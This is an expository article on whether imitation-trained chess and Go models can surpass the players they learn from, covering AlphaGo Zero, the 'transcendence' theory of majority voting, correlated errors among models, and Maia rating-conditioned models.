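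None of these choices builds in the knowledge that a rook is worth more than a knight, or that a particular move is good. However, the program can use the rules to determine exactly who won, with no extra work, for as many games as it can play.

### One network, two kinds of training

AlphaZero's matches compare whole programs, which differ in search and hardware as well as in what they learned from. Silver and colleagues ran a closer comparison for AlphaGo Zero by training the same network design once on human games and once by self-play. Both programs used search when they played. The human games came from KGS, an online Go server, and the paper describes them as amateur games. The self-play program generated 4.9 million games in three days.

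They then tested both networks on games between professionals, which neither had trained on:

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Moves matched | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the result | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program started from random play and was beating it within 24 hours. Predicting strong players' moves and playing strongly are therefore separate abilities, as Allie's results also suggested. The two can still improve together. A larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, was stronger than the first and also matched more professional moves, 51.3%.

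The second row is more surprising. The error is a squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1, and a network that called every position even would score 0.25. The self-play network improved on that by 0.073 and the human-trained one by only 0.043, so a network that had never seen a human game was better at predicting who would win one. The text of the 2017 preprint states that the human-trained network was better at predicting results, which contradicts the preprint's own table. The table also gives the larger self-play network a low error, 0.180, so one wrong number would not explain the discrepancy.

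The comparison has several weaknesses as a test of human data, most obviously that the human games were by amateurs. On amateur games it had not seen in training, the human-trained network matched 60.4% of moves and had an error of 0.185, so the switch to professional games alone reduced its accuracy somewhat on both measures. A network trained on professional games might also have played better.

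The two training methods also gave different weight to predicting the result. In self-play training, errors in the value counted as much as errors in the policy. With human data they counted a hundredth as much, to keep the network from memorising the results of its training games. This probably explains part of the difference in the second row. It may also have contributed to the human-trained program's defeat, since its search relied on the network's value estimates.

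The training targets differed as well. A human game gives one move per position, which might be a mistake. A search of 1,600 visits, the number AlphaGo Zero used, compares several moves and usually improves on the policy that guided it. The self-play network could also keep generating new games as it got stronger, while the human games stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that self-play with search beat imitation of a fixed set of amateur games, but not how much of the advantage came from avoiding human moves and how much from better targets, more reliable values and new games.

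AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, whose training had started from human games, by 89 games to 11, but this does not settle the question either. Master also used hand-designed features. A contributor to *LCZero update*, citing a talk by AlphaGo's project leader, David Silver, says Master's network had half as many layers as Zero's.

### Mistakes against perfect play

An engine can beat every person and every other program without playing perfectly. With perfect play on both sides, chess has only one possible result from the starting position, which most experts believe is a draw, so an engine that sometimes beats itself must make mistakes. Match results do not show how many, but researchers can count mistakes in endgames with seven pieces or fewer, because computers have worked out the correct result of every such position. Databases of these results, called tablebases, show which moves keep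 a win or a draw.

Haque and colleagues used tablebases to test a strong self-play network from the Leela project on every position with three or four pieces in which it was possible to go wrong. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slow win was not a mistake. They tested the network's policy alone and with a search of 400 visits. In the four-piece endings, where each side has a king and one other piece, the results were:

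| Ending | Positions | Mistakes, policy only | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |

With four pieces on the board, the policy alone went wrong in about one position in 430, and the search reduced this to one in 29,000. With three pieces, the program made no mistakes when it searched. But these positions are about as simple as chess gets, and no one can check positions with 20 or 30 pieces in the same way.

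Training mattered more than search in these endings. Haque and colleagues also tested a network that had been updated only 60 times from its random start. With search, this early network made more than three times as many mistakes in the four-piece endings as the strong network did without search.

The strong network's policy tended to make more mistakes in rare kinds of position. In the ending of queen against rook, for example, only 3.4% of the positions tested were draws, and the policy went wrong in 2% of them. A search of 400 visits lowered this to 0.03%, and one of 1,600 visits to about 0.001%. Such positions had not yet been counted in the network's training games, so it is not certain that a lack of practice caused the errors.

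Sometimes a short search made things worse. In one position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by advancing the pawn to d4. If both sides then race to promote, each gets a queen on the fifth move, and White can force checkmate or win the black queen with a series of checks. Moving the king to b3 instead wastes time and allows a draw.

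The policy gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability than the king move, 0.356 to 0.348. But the estimated value was a little higher after the king move, so the search still chose that move, which only draws, after 1,600 visits, twice as many as AlphaZero used in training. The average result for the pawn move rose sharply after about 2,200 visits, once the search was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 visits on the program chose the pawn move.

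## The argument that imitation cannot beat its sources

DeepMind said it trained without human games partly because they limit what a program can learn. Silver and colleagues wrote that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance" of systems trained on it. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist not involved in the research, told Quanta Magazine (2017) that when programs are trained by imitation, "the best you can do is learn to imitate humans". People who train language models still make this argument. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator.

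A ceiling is a level of play that a training method cannot exceed, however much data or computing power it gets. A weak imitation model does not prove that imitation has a ceiling, because more games or a larger network might improve the model. Proving a ceiling requires a general argument with true premises.

### The argument step by step

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, put the argument in precise form and looked for conditions under which it fails. (This is a different team from the one that built Allie.) They assume unlimited data and a network that can fit it perfectly. For each position in the data, one of k players, picked at random, supplies the move. The argument then runs as follows:

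1. Training makes the model's policy equal to the average of the players' policies, because that policy has the lowest cross-entropy loss.
2. The model plays by sampling from this policy.
3. Expected reward is linear in the policy, so an equal mixture of two policies earns exactly halfway between what each earns alone.
4. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the model cannot beat its best source.

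Suppose a position has three moves, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Player A chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and earns 0.7 on average. Player B chooses them with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and earns 0.4. A model trained equally on both chooses them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and earns 0.55, which is halfway between the two players and less than A earns.

The general proof is just as short. Let r(x, y) be the reward for move y in position x. A policy f then has an expected reward of

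R(f) = average over test positions x of Σ f(y | x) × r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all moves. Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as the case in which the trained model's expected reward is higher than that of every source:

R(model) > max R(fᵢ)

If the model samples from the average policy, then

R(model) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)) / k ≤ max R(fᵢ)

and transcendence is impossible. This is their Proposition 1. It is harsher than the informal argument, because the model only equals the average of its sources and falls short of the best one unless they are all equally good.

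The proof covers single decisions in a fixed set of positions. In a whole game, a player's moves also determine which positions come next, and the expected result is no longer linear in the policy. Suppose White must find two good moves in a row to win. Player A always finds the first but never the second, and player B does the reverse, so neither ever wins. A program that copies one of them at random on each move finds both a quarter of the time. To learn this from games, it would need examples of B playing from positions that B's own first move never reaches. Even sampling from an average policy can therefore beat every source over a whole game, but only if the sources have complementary weaknesses.

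### From an average to a vote

The argument assumes that the model samples its moves from the policy it has learned. In practice, this is the easiest premise to drop, because a program can play at a lower temperature, T, which shifts probability towards its most likely moves.

Suppose three players each choose the best move half the time and otherwise make one particular mistake, different for each player. Their average policy gives the best move a probability of 1/2 and each mistake 1/6. If the best move scores 1 and a mistake scores 0, every player averages 0.5, and so does a model that samples from the average policy at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5, the model squares the probabilities, which gives 1/4 for the best move and 1/36 for each mistake. It then divides them by their sum, 1/3, so the best move's probability becomes 3/4.

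Now suppose that all three players are prone to the same mistake. They choose the best move with probability 0.4 and the mistake with probability 0.6. Lowering the temperature then makes the model play worse:

| Temperature | Chance of the best move, three different mistakes | Chance of the best move, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
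| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 |

At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the move that its sources play most often. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but the most common move can win with well under half the votes, and it can be a blunder. In the earlier rook example, the model would take the pawn every time and get checkmated, although 25 of the 100 players choose the move that avoids this.

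Zhang and colleagues prove that transcendence is possible at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always playing the most popular move earns more than the best source does. Their temperature formula differs slightly from the one used here but has the same limit. They give two cases in which the condition holds.

In one example, the data comes from a single player who usually plays the best move but sometimes picks a move at random. With 20 legal moves and a random choice 30% of the time, the best move has a probability of 0.715 and every other move 0.015. Sampling at a low temperature from a model trained on these games removes the random moves and leaves perfect play. A vote can therefore correct a single player's mistakes, as long as they vary from game to game.

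In the other case, each player is perfect in some positions and plays at random in the rest. Suppose only one player in 100 knows the best of 20 moves. The average policy gives that move a probability of 0.0595 and each of the others 0.0495, so one expert is enough to make the best move the most probable. This result depends heavily on the other 99 choosing at random. Real players who don't know the best move tend to pick the same natural-looking alternatives, and they would usually outvote the expert.

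A vote can succeed even when each voter is more often wrong than right. Suppose one player chooses the best move 45% of the time and otherwise moves the queen too far to the left, while another chooses it 45% of the time and otherwise moves the queen too far to the right. Averaging the two gives the best move 45% and each mistake 27.5%, so the best move wins. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, illustrate the idea with a complete beginner playing in front of an auditorium full of people rated 1000. The audience shouts out suggestions and the beginner plays the loudest one, which avoids any blunder that only some of the audience would make.

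Something like this happened in 2025, when Chess.com users chose their moves by vote and drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). Carlsen called their play "very, very sound" but "maybe not going for the most enterprising options". The draw is weak evidence that voting improves play, since it was one game and the voters were not independent. According to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, they had advisers, and the game was Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

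### The ChessFormer experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained ChessFormer, a transformer with 50 million parameters that predicts the text of a game one character at a time. It is not given the board or the rules, and nothing prevents it from producing an illegal move. ChessFormer is unrelated to Chessformer, the architecture behind Maia-3.

The training games came from the roughly one billion played on Lichess between January and October 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a set limit: 1000, 1300 or 1500. They did not give the models the players' ratings.

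Each model then played 100 games against each of three weakened levels of Stockfish. Zhang and colleagues had first estimated the levels' Lichess ratings by having them play several hundred games against Maia networks on the site. The estimates were about 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error of 45 to 59 points. ChessFormer lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

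| Model | Highest rating in the training games | Approximate rating at a temperature of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | 1000 | 1450–1500 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | 1300 | 1500 |
| ChessFormer 1500 | 1500 | 1500 |

ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 beat the rating cap on their training games, though only at low temperatures, while ChessFormer 1500 did not. For ChessFormer 1000 the gain is at least 450 points, far more than the uncertainty in Stockfish's ratings. The rule about illegal moves probably didn't create this gain, because it is harsher on low temperatures than on high ones. At a temperature near zero, five attempts will nearly always produce the same move.

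In a second analysis, Zhang and colleagues examined where the improvement came from. They took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and had full-strength Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. Lowering the temperature raised this chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, from 37.8% to 39.95%. The model's move matched Stockfish's first choice 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

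The gains varied by position and exceeded five points in some. In one example, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every move except one loses a lot of material. The low-temperature model plays the one sound move, while the model at a temperature of one sometimes plays the others. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder at a critical point. If they blunder at different points, a vote removes most of the blunders.

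### Why the strongest sources gave no gain

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. They say that a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that random mistakes do not explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000.

Diversity here is the entropy of the moves people chose in a position, divided by the logarithm of the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if people choose all legal moves equally often. The measurement covered only positions with more than 100 recorded moves in a sample of a million games from each dataset, or about 3,000 positions per dataset. Diversity was highest in the games capped at a rating of 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

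This is consistent with their explanation, but entropy does not show whether the most common move is the best one, which the theory depends on. A 60–40 split between two sensible moves has the same entropy whether the 60% are right or wrong, but a vote finds the best move only if they are right. The positions are also mostly openings and endgames, because middlegame positions rarely recur, and variety in the opening often reflects taste rather than error.

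All three models also ended up at about the same rating, as would be expected if something other than the data stopped them at 1500, such as the small size of the network or the difficulty of following a game from text alone. Training a larger network that sees the board on games with the same rating caps could test this. Zhang and Malach cite as inspiration the finding that the Maia network for players rated 1100 to 1199 consistently plays at about 1500. Maia sees the board and has a different design, so gains from weak players' games are not limited to ChessFormer, but this doesn't explain why ChessFormer 1500 made no progress.

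The ratings are also indirect. ChessFormer did not play against people, and weakened versions of Stockfish make different mistakes from people, so a model's rating against those versions may not carry over to human opponents.

Zhang and colleagues ran two further experiments outside chess. In a simulation, five sources each used a differently distorted version of the correct rule to sort random data into ten classes. A model trained on their labels beat the best source when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. This supports the theory, but the simulation was designed to make the sources' errors independent. Zhang and colleagues also found that language models answered questions about Wikipedia articles better at lower temperatures. That test doesn't show transcendence, because it didn't compare the models with the people whose writing they had learned from.

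### Shared mistakes set a floor

Human chess mistakes are partly shared. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected positions that had each occurred more than ten times and trained a model to predict which ones more than 10% of players had blundered in. This was easier than predicting whether one particular player would blunder, so some positions are recognisable traps for players in general. But a blunder wins a vote among players only if it is more popular than any good move, and attracting 15% of them isn't enough by itself.

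*Odds Law* (2026) gives a theorem about how much damage shared mistakes can do. Suppose many voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, and a shared circumstance S, such as the type of position, determines each voter's chance p(S) of being right. Once S is fixed, the voters are independent. As their number grows,

chance that the majority is wrong → chance that p(S) < 1/2

For example, suppose each player finds the better of two moves 70% of the time in ordinary positions and 30% of the time in traps. If one position in ten is a trap, each player is right 66% of the time. A majority vote of a very large group is right in all the ordinary positions and wrong in all the traps, so it is right 90% of the time. This is better than any single player, but adding more voters cannot raise it above 90%.

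With better players, the same vote can be less accurate than a single player. Suppose that each player is right 95% of the time in ordinary positions and 40% of the time in traps, and that a fifth of positions are traps. Each player is right 84% of the time overall, but the vote is right only 80% of the time. The vote has few random mistakes to correct in ordinary positions, and in traps it picks the wrong move, though each player alone would find the right one 40% of the time. Something similar might have happened with ChessFormer 1500, though no one has measured whether its training games contained enough shared mistakes to cause this.

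*Odds Law* also shows how quickly extra voters lose their value. If the correlation between any two voters is γ, then n of them have the same effect on the spread of the vote as

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent voters. This number never exceeds 1/γ, so with a correlation of 0.2, even a million voters are worth only five.

Researchers have measured such correlations more closely among language models than among chess players. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine models with an average correlation of 0.391, which by the formula makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected with independent errors.

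A vote can also be less accurate than its best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting could not identify which one. When models were wrong about the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

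A model distilled from a teacher can also pick up the teacher's mistakes. *HuluOPD* (2026) describes two small medical models that learned from specialist models without access to correct answers. When student and teacher were both wrong, the students chose the teacher's wrong option 55% and 44% of the time before training, and 72% and 65% of the time afterwards. Both students still improved a lot overall.

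### Can training on a vote correct it?

A fixed vote can't correct a mistake that most voters make. Training a model on the results of votes might correct it, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns from one can change its answer to another.

Two papers from 2026 tested this on language models. In both, a model answered each problem many times, and training rewarded answers that matched the most common one, even when that answer was wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model trained on 32 problems, and almost all of its initial majority answers were wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority answers to these problems were consistently wrong, so training had reinforced the errors. Yet the model improved on other tests.

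*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that the model's most common answer was wrong at the start for 66 of 134 hard mathematics problems. After 20 steps, it was right for 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would be expected from sampling luck alone.

In these experiments, learning from votes improved skills that carried over to other problems, and this sometimes overturned a wrong majority. But 53 of the 66 wrong majorities remained wrong. A chess model might similarly learn from many ordinary positions how to avoid a trap that catches most players, but these experiments did not test that.

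### Selection and generalization

Voting is only one way a model can outperform its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways and calls voting "skill denoising" because it removes random errors. In skill selection, the model learns from whichever source knows most about a given situation. In skill generalization, it combines what different sources know to handle a situation that none of them could handle alone.

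The argument assumes that every source contributes equally in every position, and selection removes that assumption. Suppose player A chooses the best move 90% of the time in endgames and 30% of the time in openings, while player B does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of opening and endgame positions, each player is right 60% of the time. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both players in each phase, and sampled at a temperature of one, is also right 60% of the time. But if A supplies 80% of the endgame examples and B supplies 80% of the opening examples, the model is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time at the same temperature, which is better than either player.

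For two sources, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence of this kind requires

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

where r_a and r_b are the sources' expected rewards in a situation, and g_a and g_b are the shares of the training examples that each supplies for it. Each source must, on balance, supply more data where it is better. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since one source might be so much better overall that the mixture still falls short of it. Chess data may meet it to some extent, because people tend to play openings they have studied.

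To test the three mechanisms separately, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts. They trained language models on short texts that simulated experts wrote about this world. Because the facts were invented, the models could not have learned them elsewhere.

In the denoising test, each expert knew only some of the facts and held an independent false belief about each of the others. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of one, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. These results confirm the voting theory in a setting designed to make the experts' errors independent.

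In the selection test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy if they wrote mainly about what they knew. Its accuracy fell as they wrote more often about other areas.

Generalization was much harder. The model had to answer questions such as which award a film's screenwriter had received, when one expert knew who the screenwriter was and another knew about the award. It also saw up to 80,000 examples of two-step questions that a single expert could answer. It then correctly answered 34% of the questions that no single expert could answer, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. More varied wording in the texts raised this to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate answer first, it got more than 60% right. As Abreu and colleagues point out, this makes the problem one of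 selection again, because some expert knows the answer to each step.

Abreu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why a model might learn to combine facts. Storing every two-step answer separately takes one entry per example, while combining single facts takes one entry per fact plus a fixed overhead. A learner that prefers simple solutions should therefore start combining facts once it has seen more two-step examples than there are facts. In their experiment, the model saw 80,000 examples and there were 54,500 facts, yet it failed on about two thirds of the questions. Unless the overhead is large, a preference for simple solutions doesn't adequately explain how real networks learn.

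A chess model needs some generalization even to take a vote among its sources. After about 15 moves, most positions do not appear in the training games, so there are no recorded moves to count. The model has to infer from similar positions what its sources would play, and the quality of the vote depends on which positions it treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their experiment and their theory, which assumes that every source covers every position.

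### Inexact copies

The argument for a ceiling also assumes that training makes the model match its sources. If the match is imperfect, the differences can be improvements. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) studied two students that each learned from a teacher model to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Partway through training, both students outperformed their teachers. They solved 57.4% of the tasks the teachers usually failed, while the teachers solved 16.0% and 4.7%. They also solved more than 93% of the tasks the teachers usually solved.

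The students learned useful actions from the teacher faster than they lost useful habits of their own. In one task, heating an apple, a student learned to go to the microwave, which it had almost never done before. The teacher rarely chose the next action, "heat apple", but the student still chose it more than half the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem about perfect imitation, because the student started with skills its teacher lacked. An imitation model that starts from random weights has no such skills to keep.

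### Moves that no source plays

Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, which a vote cannot provide. If only 2% of players find a brilliant move, a model that samples at a temperature of one will play it 2% of the time. At a low temperature, it will play a more popular move instead. A vote removes rare good moves along with rare blunders, and it cannot add a move that no one plays. Zhang and colleagues write that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

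Self-play has no such restriction, because its search also tries moves that the policy rarely chooses. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professional Go players use, but it eventually preferred some that were previously unknown.

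## Asking an imitation model for stronger play

A vote can't add a move that no source plays, but skill conditioning offers another way to get better moves from an imitation model, by letting the user request a higher rating. CSSLab's download page for *Maia-3* lists separate settings for the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the temperature. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) present a model that takes the request as an English sentence, and they found that its policy changes continuously with the rating in the sentence.

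Asking for play rated 2000 is different from asking for 4000, because many people in the training data are rated 2000 and nobody is rated 4000. When the data includes players with the requested rating, the model can imitate them specifically. Suppose that in the earlier rook position 80% of players rated 1100 take the pawn and get checkmated, while only 10% of players rated 2000 do. A model trained equally on both groups without ratings gives the capture a 45% probability. With ratings as input, it can give 80% or 10%, depending on the rating requested. Asking for 2000 therefore removes the weaker players' mistakes from the average, but this selection alone doesn't make the model better than players rated 2000.

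A model can learn about skill without being given ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model on the text of real games. The model learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps predict the next character. Karvonen derived a list of numbers that represents skill and added it to the model's internal state, which raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times. That ratio doesn't show how the model then compared with the players whose games it had learned from.

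### What a model knows when it plays badly

A model asked to play at 1100 could overlook a threat because it doesn't represent the threat, or because it represents the threat but still predicts a move that ignores it. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in Maia-2, which has 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above.

The researchers ran Maia-2 on positions from Lichess at all 11 rating settings, always giving both players the same rating. They kept a position only if the model's top move was wrong at low settings but matched the engine's best move from some higher setting upward. The move at the lowest setting also had to be a blunder, defined as a loss of more than 10 percentage points in winning chances. About 1.15 million positions remained. Because of this selection, Maia-2 is always wrong on them at its lowest setting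 and always right at its highest, so the results below don't describe its accuracy in ordinary games.

Jiao and colleagues used probes to find out what the model represents. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, here 1,024 of them, to predict whether some fact about the position is true. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, separately at each setting. One concept is whether a knight simultaneously attacks two pieces more valuable than itself. Most of the others concern a single square, for example whether the piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. Half the positions for each concept contained it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

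The probes were right about 96% of the time, and for a typical concept their accuracy varied by about 0.6 percentage points across the skill settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were about 93% accurate at the lowest. Maia-2 therefore represents these concepts about equally well whether it is imitating a beginner or an expert.

This stability is not very surprising, because Maia-2 extracts features from the board before the rating has any influence. All 172 concepts depend only on the current board. They don't include plans or sequences of moves, which might well fade at lower rating settings. A probe can also detect information that the network never uses to choose a move.

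Jiao and colleagues therefore tested whether the information was enough to produce better moves. They froze the network except for its output layer, which converts the 1,024 numbers into a score for each move and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They then retrained this layer to give the best move at every setting, with a separate copy for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions.

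They also tried steering, which changes the numbers that feed into the output layer but not the layer itself. For this they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal numbers as a long list of features, most of which are zero in any given position. They amplified the features most closely associated with a concept and, as a control, amplified random features. The table gives the share of positions in which the model chose the best move.

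| Requested rating | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

An output layer of this kind can only reweight the numbers it receives, so the low-rated states must already contain most of what the better moves require. When Jiao and colleagues trained the layer only on states from the highest setting, it still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so it did not need to memorise how to correct low-rated states.

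The experiment gave the model some help, however. Each output layer was trained and tested on positions in which the best move dealt with one particular concept, so it could do well by always attending to that concept. In a real game, players have to work out for themselves which features of the board matter, and this ability may be much of what a beginner lacks. When Jiao and colleagues tested the retrained layers on positions about other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the unchanged model in every band except the lowest, so the method doesn't produce a generally stronger player.

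The experiment also couldn't have produced a player stronger than Maia-2's best setting. The training target was the move Maia-2 predicts when set to a rating of 2000 or more, and the study includes only positions where that move is right. A perfect score would mean that a model set to imitate a beginner chose the same moves as one set to imitate a strong club player. The experiment shows that strong human play can be recovered from a model playing weakly, but it provides no evidence of play beyond that level.

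Within that limit, the finding shows that weak play can understate what a model represents internally. An examiner who saw Maia-2 only at its lowest setting would conclude that it failed to detect threats that its internal states represent. Jiao and colleagues therefore recommend testing models under several conditions, but they note that their results don't show that language models work the same way, or that weak answers from a model are deliberate concealment. The finding also matters for teaching software that simulates students, because a simulated beginner can make a beginner's mistakes while internally representing information that a real beginner lacks.

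### The top of the human range

Requests for a particular rating become less reliable near the highest ratings in the training data. Zhang and colleagues, who built Allie, tested a version that always requested a rating of 2500 and played its most probable move, without search. Against people rated about 2500, it performed at 2260, 240 points below the request. It still played better than Allie did when sampling moves at a temperature of one, as expected if choosing the most probable move works like a vote among strong players. Only the version with adaptive search matched opponents rated about 2500.

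Prediction of human moves also stops improving at the highest ratings. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) tested the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3 on fast games by players at different levels. The model matched 57.1% of moves by players rated between 1000 and 2500, 62.9% between 2700 and 2800, 59.8% between 2900 and 3000, and 61.1% above 3000.

One reason is a shortage of data. Monroe and colleagues balanced Maia-3's training games across rating bands 100 points wide, but put every game with an average rating above 2600 into a single band, so the whole range above 2600 supplied no more games than the range from 1500 to 1600. Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess* accordingly lists Maia's target range as 600 to 2600.

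Carlson found that accounts labelled as bots, or flagged by Lichess for breaking its rules, made up 76% to 98% of the unfiltered data rated above 3000. A model trained on those games without filtering would largely learn to imitate engines. Carlson removed these accounts and calls the rest verified humans, though some may have cheated without Lichess detecting it.

Matilda adds information from an engine to Maia-3. Maia-3 proposes its 16 most probable moves. Even for players rated above 3000, the move the person played is among them 99.7% of the time. Stockfish scores each of the 16, and a small network uses the scores to adjust the moves' probabilities. Carlson trained this network to predict human moves, so it learns when the engine's scores should change the prediction. On blitz moves by verified humans rated above 3000, this raised prediction accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%.

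The next table shows how much Matilda reduced Maia-3's cross-entropy loss on blitz games. The last two columns come from a smaller experiment on blitz and slower games, in which Carlson trained otherwise identical networks with and without engine scores.

| Player's rating | Matilda compared with Maia-3 | Effect of Stockfish's scores | Effect of Leela's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2700–2800 | 0.4% | not tested | not tested |
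| 2800–2900 | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.6% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| above 3000 | 18.5% | 9.6% | 6.6% |

The networks without engine scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so extra games by strong players explain little of the gain in that experiment. A larger network might explain more. On a set of slower games, the 79-million-parameter Maia-3 matched 58.0% of moves by players rated above 2800, compared with 56.8% for the version Carlson used. Monroe and colleagues also found that a larger network improved predictions of strong players' moves several times more than those of weak players' moves.

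In blitz, Carlson gave Matilda engine scores only for players rated 2800 or more, so the small gain below 2800 in the first row does not show whether the scores are useful there. Allie's search, which used no outside engine, improved predictions for players rated about 2300 and above.

### Recognition and calculation

Carlson takes these results as evidence that elite players recognise promising moves at a glance, then calculate to check a few of them. Maia-3 imitates the recognition well but can't imitate the calculation without search. This account of elite play goes back to the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who studied how chess masters think.

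In support, Carlson points to positions where Maia-3's favourite move was at least 100 centipawns worse than the best candidate and the player chose Stockfish's top move instead. Engine scores reduced the prediction loss in these positions by 41%, more than in any other group. But there were only 886 of them, and the scores made predictions about 4% worse whenever the player didn't choose the engine's top move. Much of the overall gain could therefore come simply from elite players often choosing the engine's move. They might find it by calculating, but they might also find it through better intuition or remember it from analysis done at home with an engine.

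A replication in Go makes it less likely that memorised engine analysis is the main explanation. Search scores improved predictions of professionals' moves by 1.8% in games from 2014 and 2015, before Go engines were stronger than professionals, and by a statistically indistinguishable 2.2% in games from 2025. The effect was close to zero for strong amateurs, but Carlson used a different search for their games, so the comparison with professionals is weaker evidence.

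The evidence on thinking time fits poorly with the theory that the engine scores stand in for calculation. If they do, they should help most when players have time to calculate, yet Matilda's improvement over Maia-3 was 4.1% when players had less than 10 seconds left and 2.6% when they had more than a minute. This doesn't refute the theory, because players run short of time late in the game, where Matilda helps more anyway, and Maia-3 never trained on hurried moves. Matilda's improvement was larger in slower games than in blitz, which fits the theory better, but Maia-3 was at a disadvantage in slower games because it had trained only on blitz.

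It is still plausible that elite players combine recognition and calculation, particularly because Allie needed search to play at 2500. Matilda's results alone can't establish this, since they show that engine scores help predict elite moves but not how the players found them. The results also measure prediction rather than playing strength, and much of the added information comes from an engine far stronger than any person.

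### Requesting a rating that nobody has

Maia-3 accepts ratings up to 5000 and represents each one as a mixture of a weak and a strong embedding. The strong embedding makes up 52% of the mixture for a player rated 2600 and 66% for a player rated 3300. Requesting a rating of 4000 raises its share to 80%, which is higher than for any human player in the training games.

The training loss adds up errors only over games that people have played. Imagine two networks that give identical predictions for every rating up to 3300, but at 4000 one plays brilliantly and the other gives away its queen. Both have the same loss, so training does not favor the first. There is also no correct prediction to learn at 4000, because no player has ever had that rating.

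Asking for a rating higher than any in the training data could still work if the network continued a trend. As an invented example, suppose 5% of players rated 1600 find a certain strong move, and the odds of finding it triple with every 500 points. At 2600, 32% find it, and a more popular alternative could still win a vote among them. If the network continued the trend, it would give the strong move a probability of 59% at 3100 and 81% at 3600. Extrapolation could therefore promote a good move that a vote would reject, though only if some people already play it. But some moves become more popular with rating for other reasons, such as opening fashion, and continuing those trends wouldn't improve the play.

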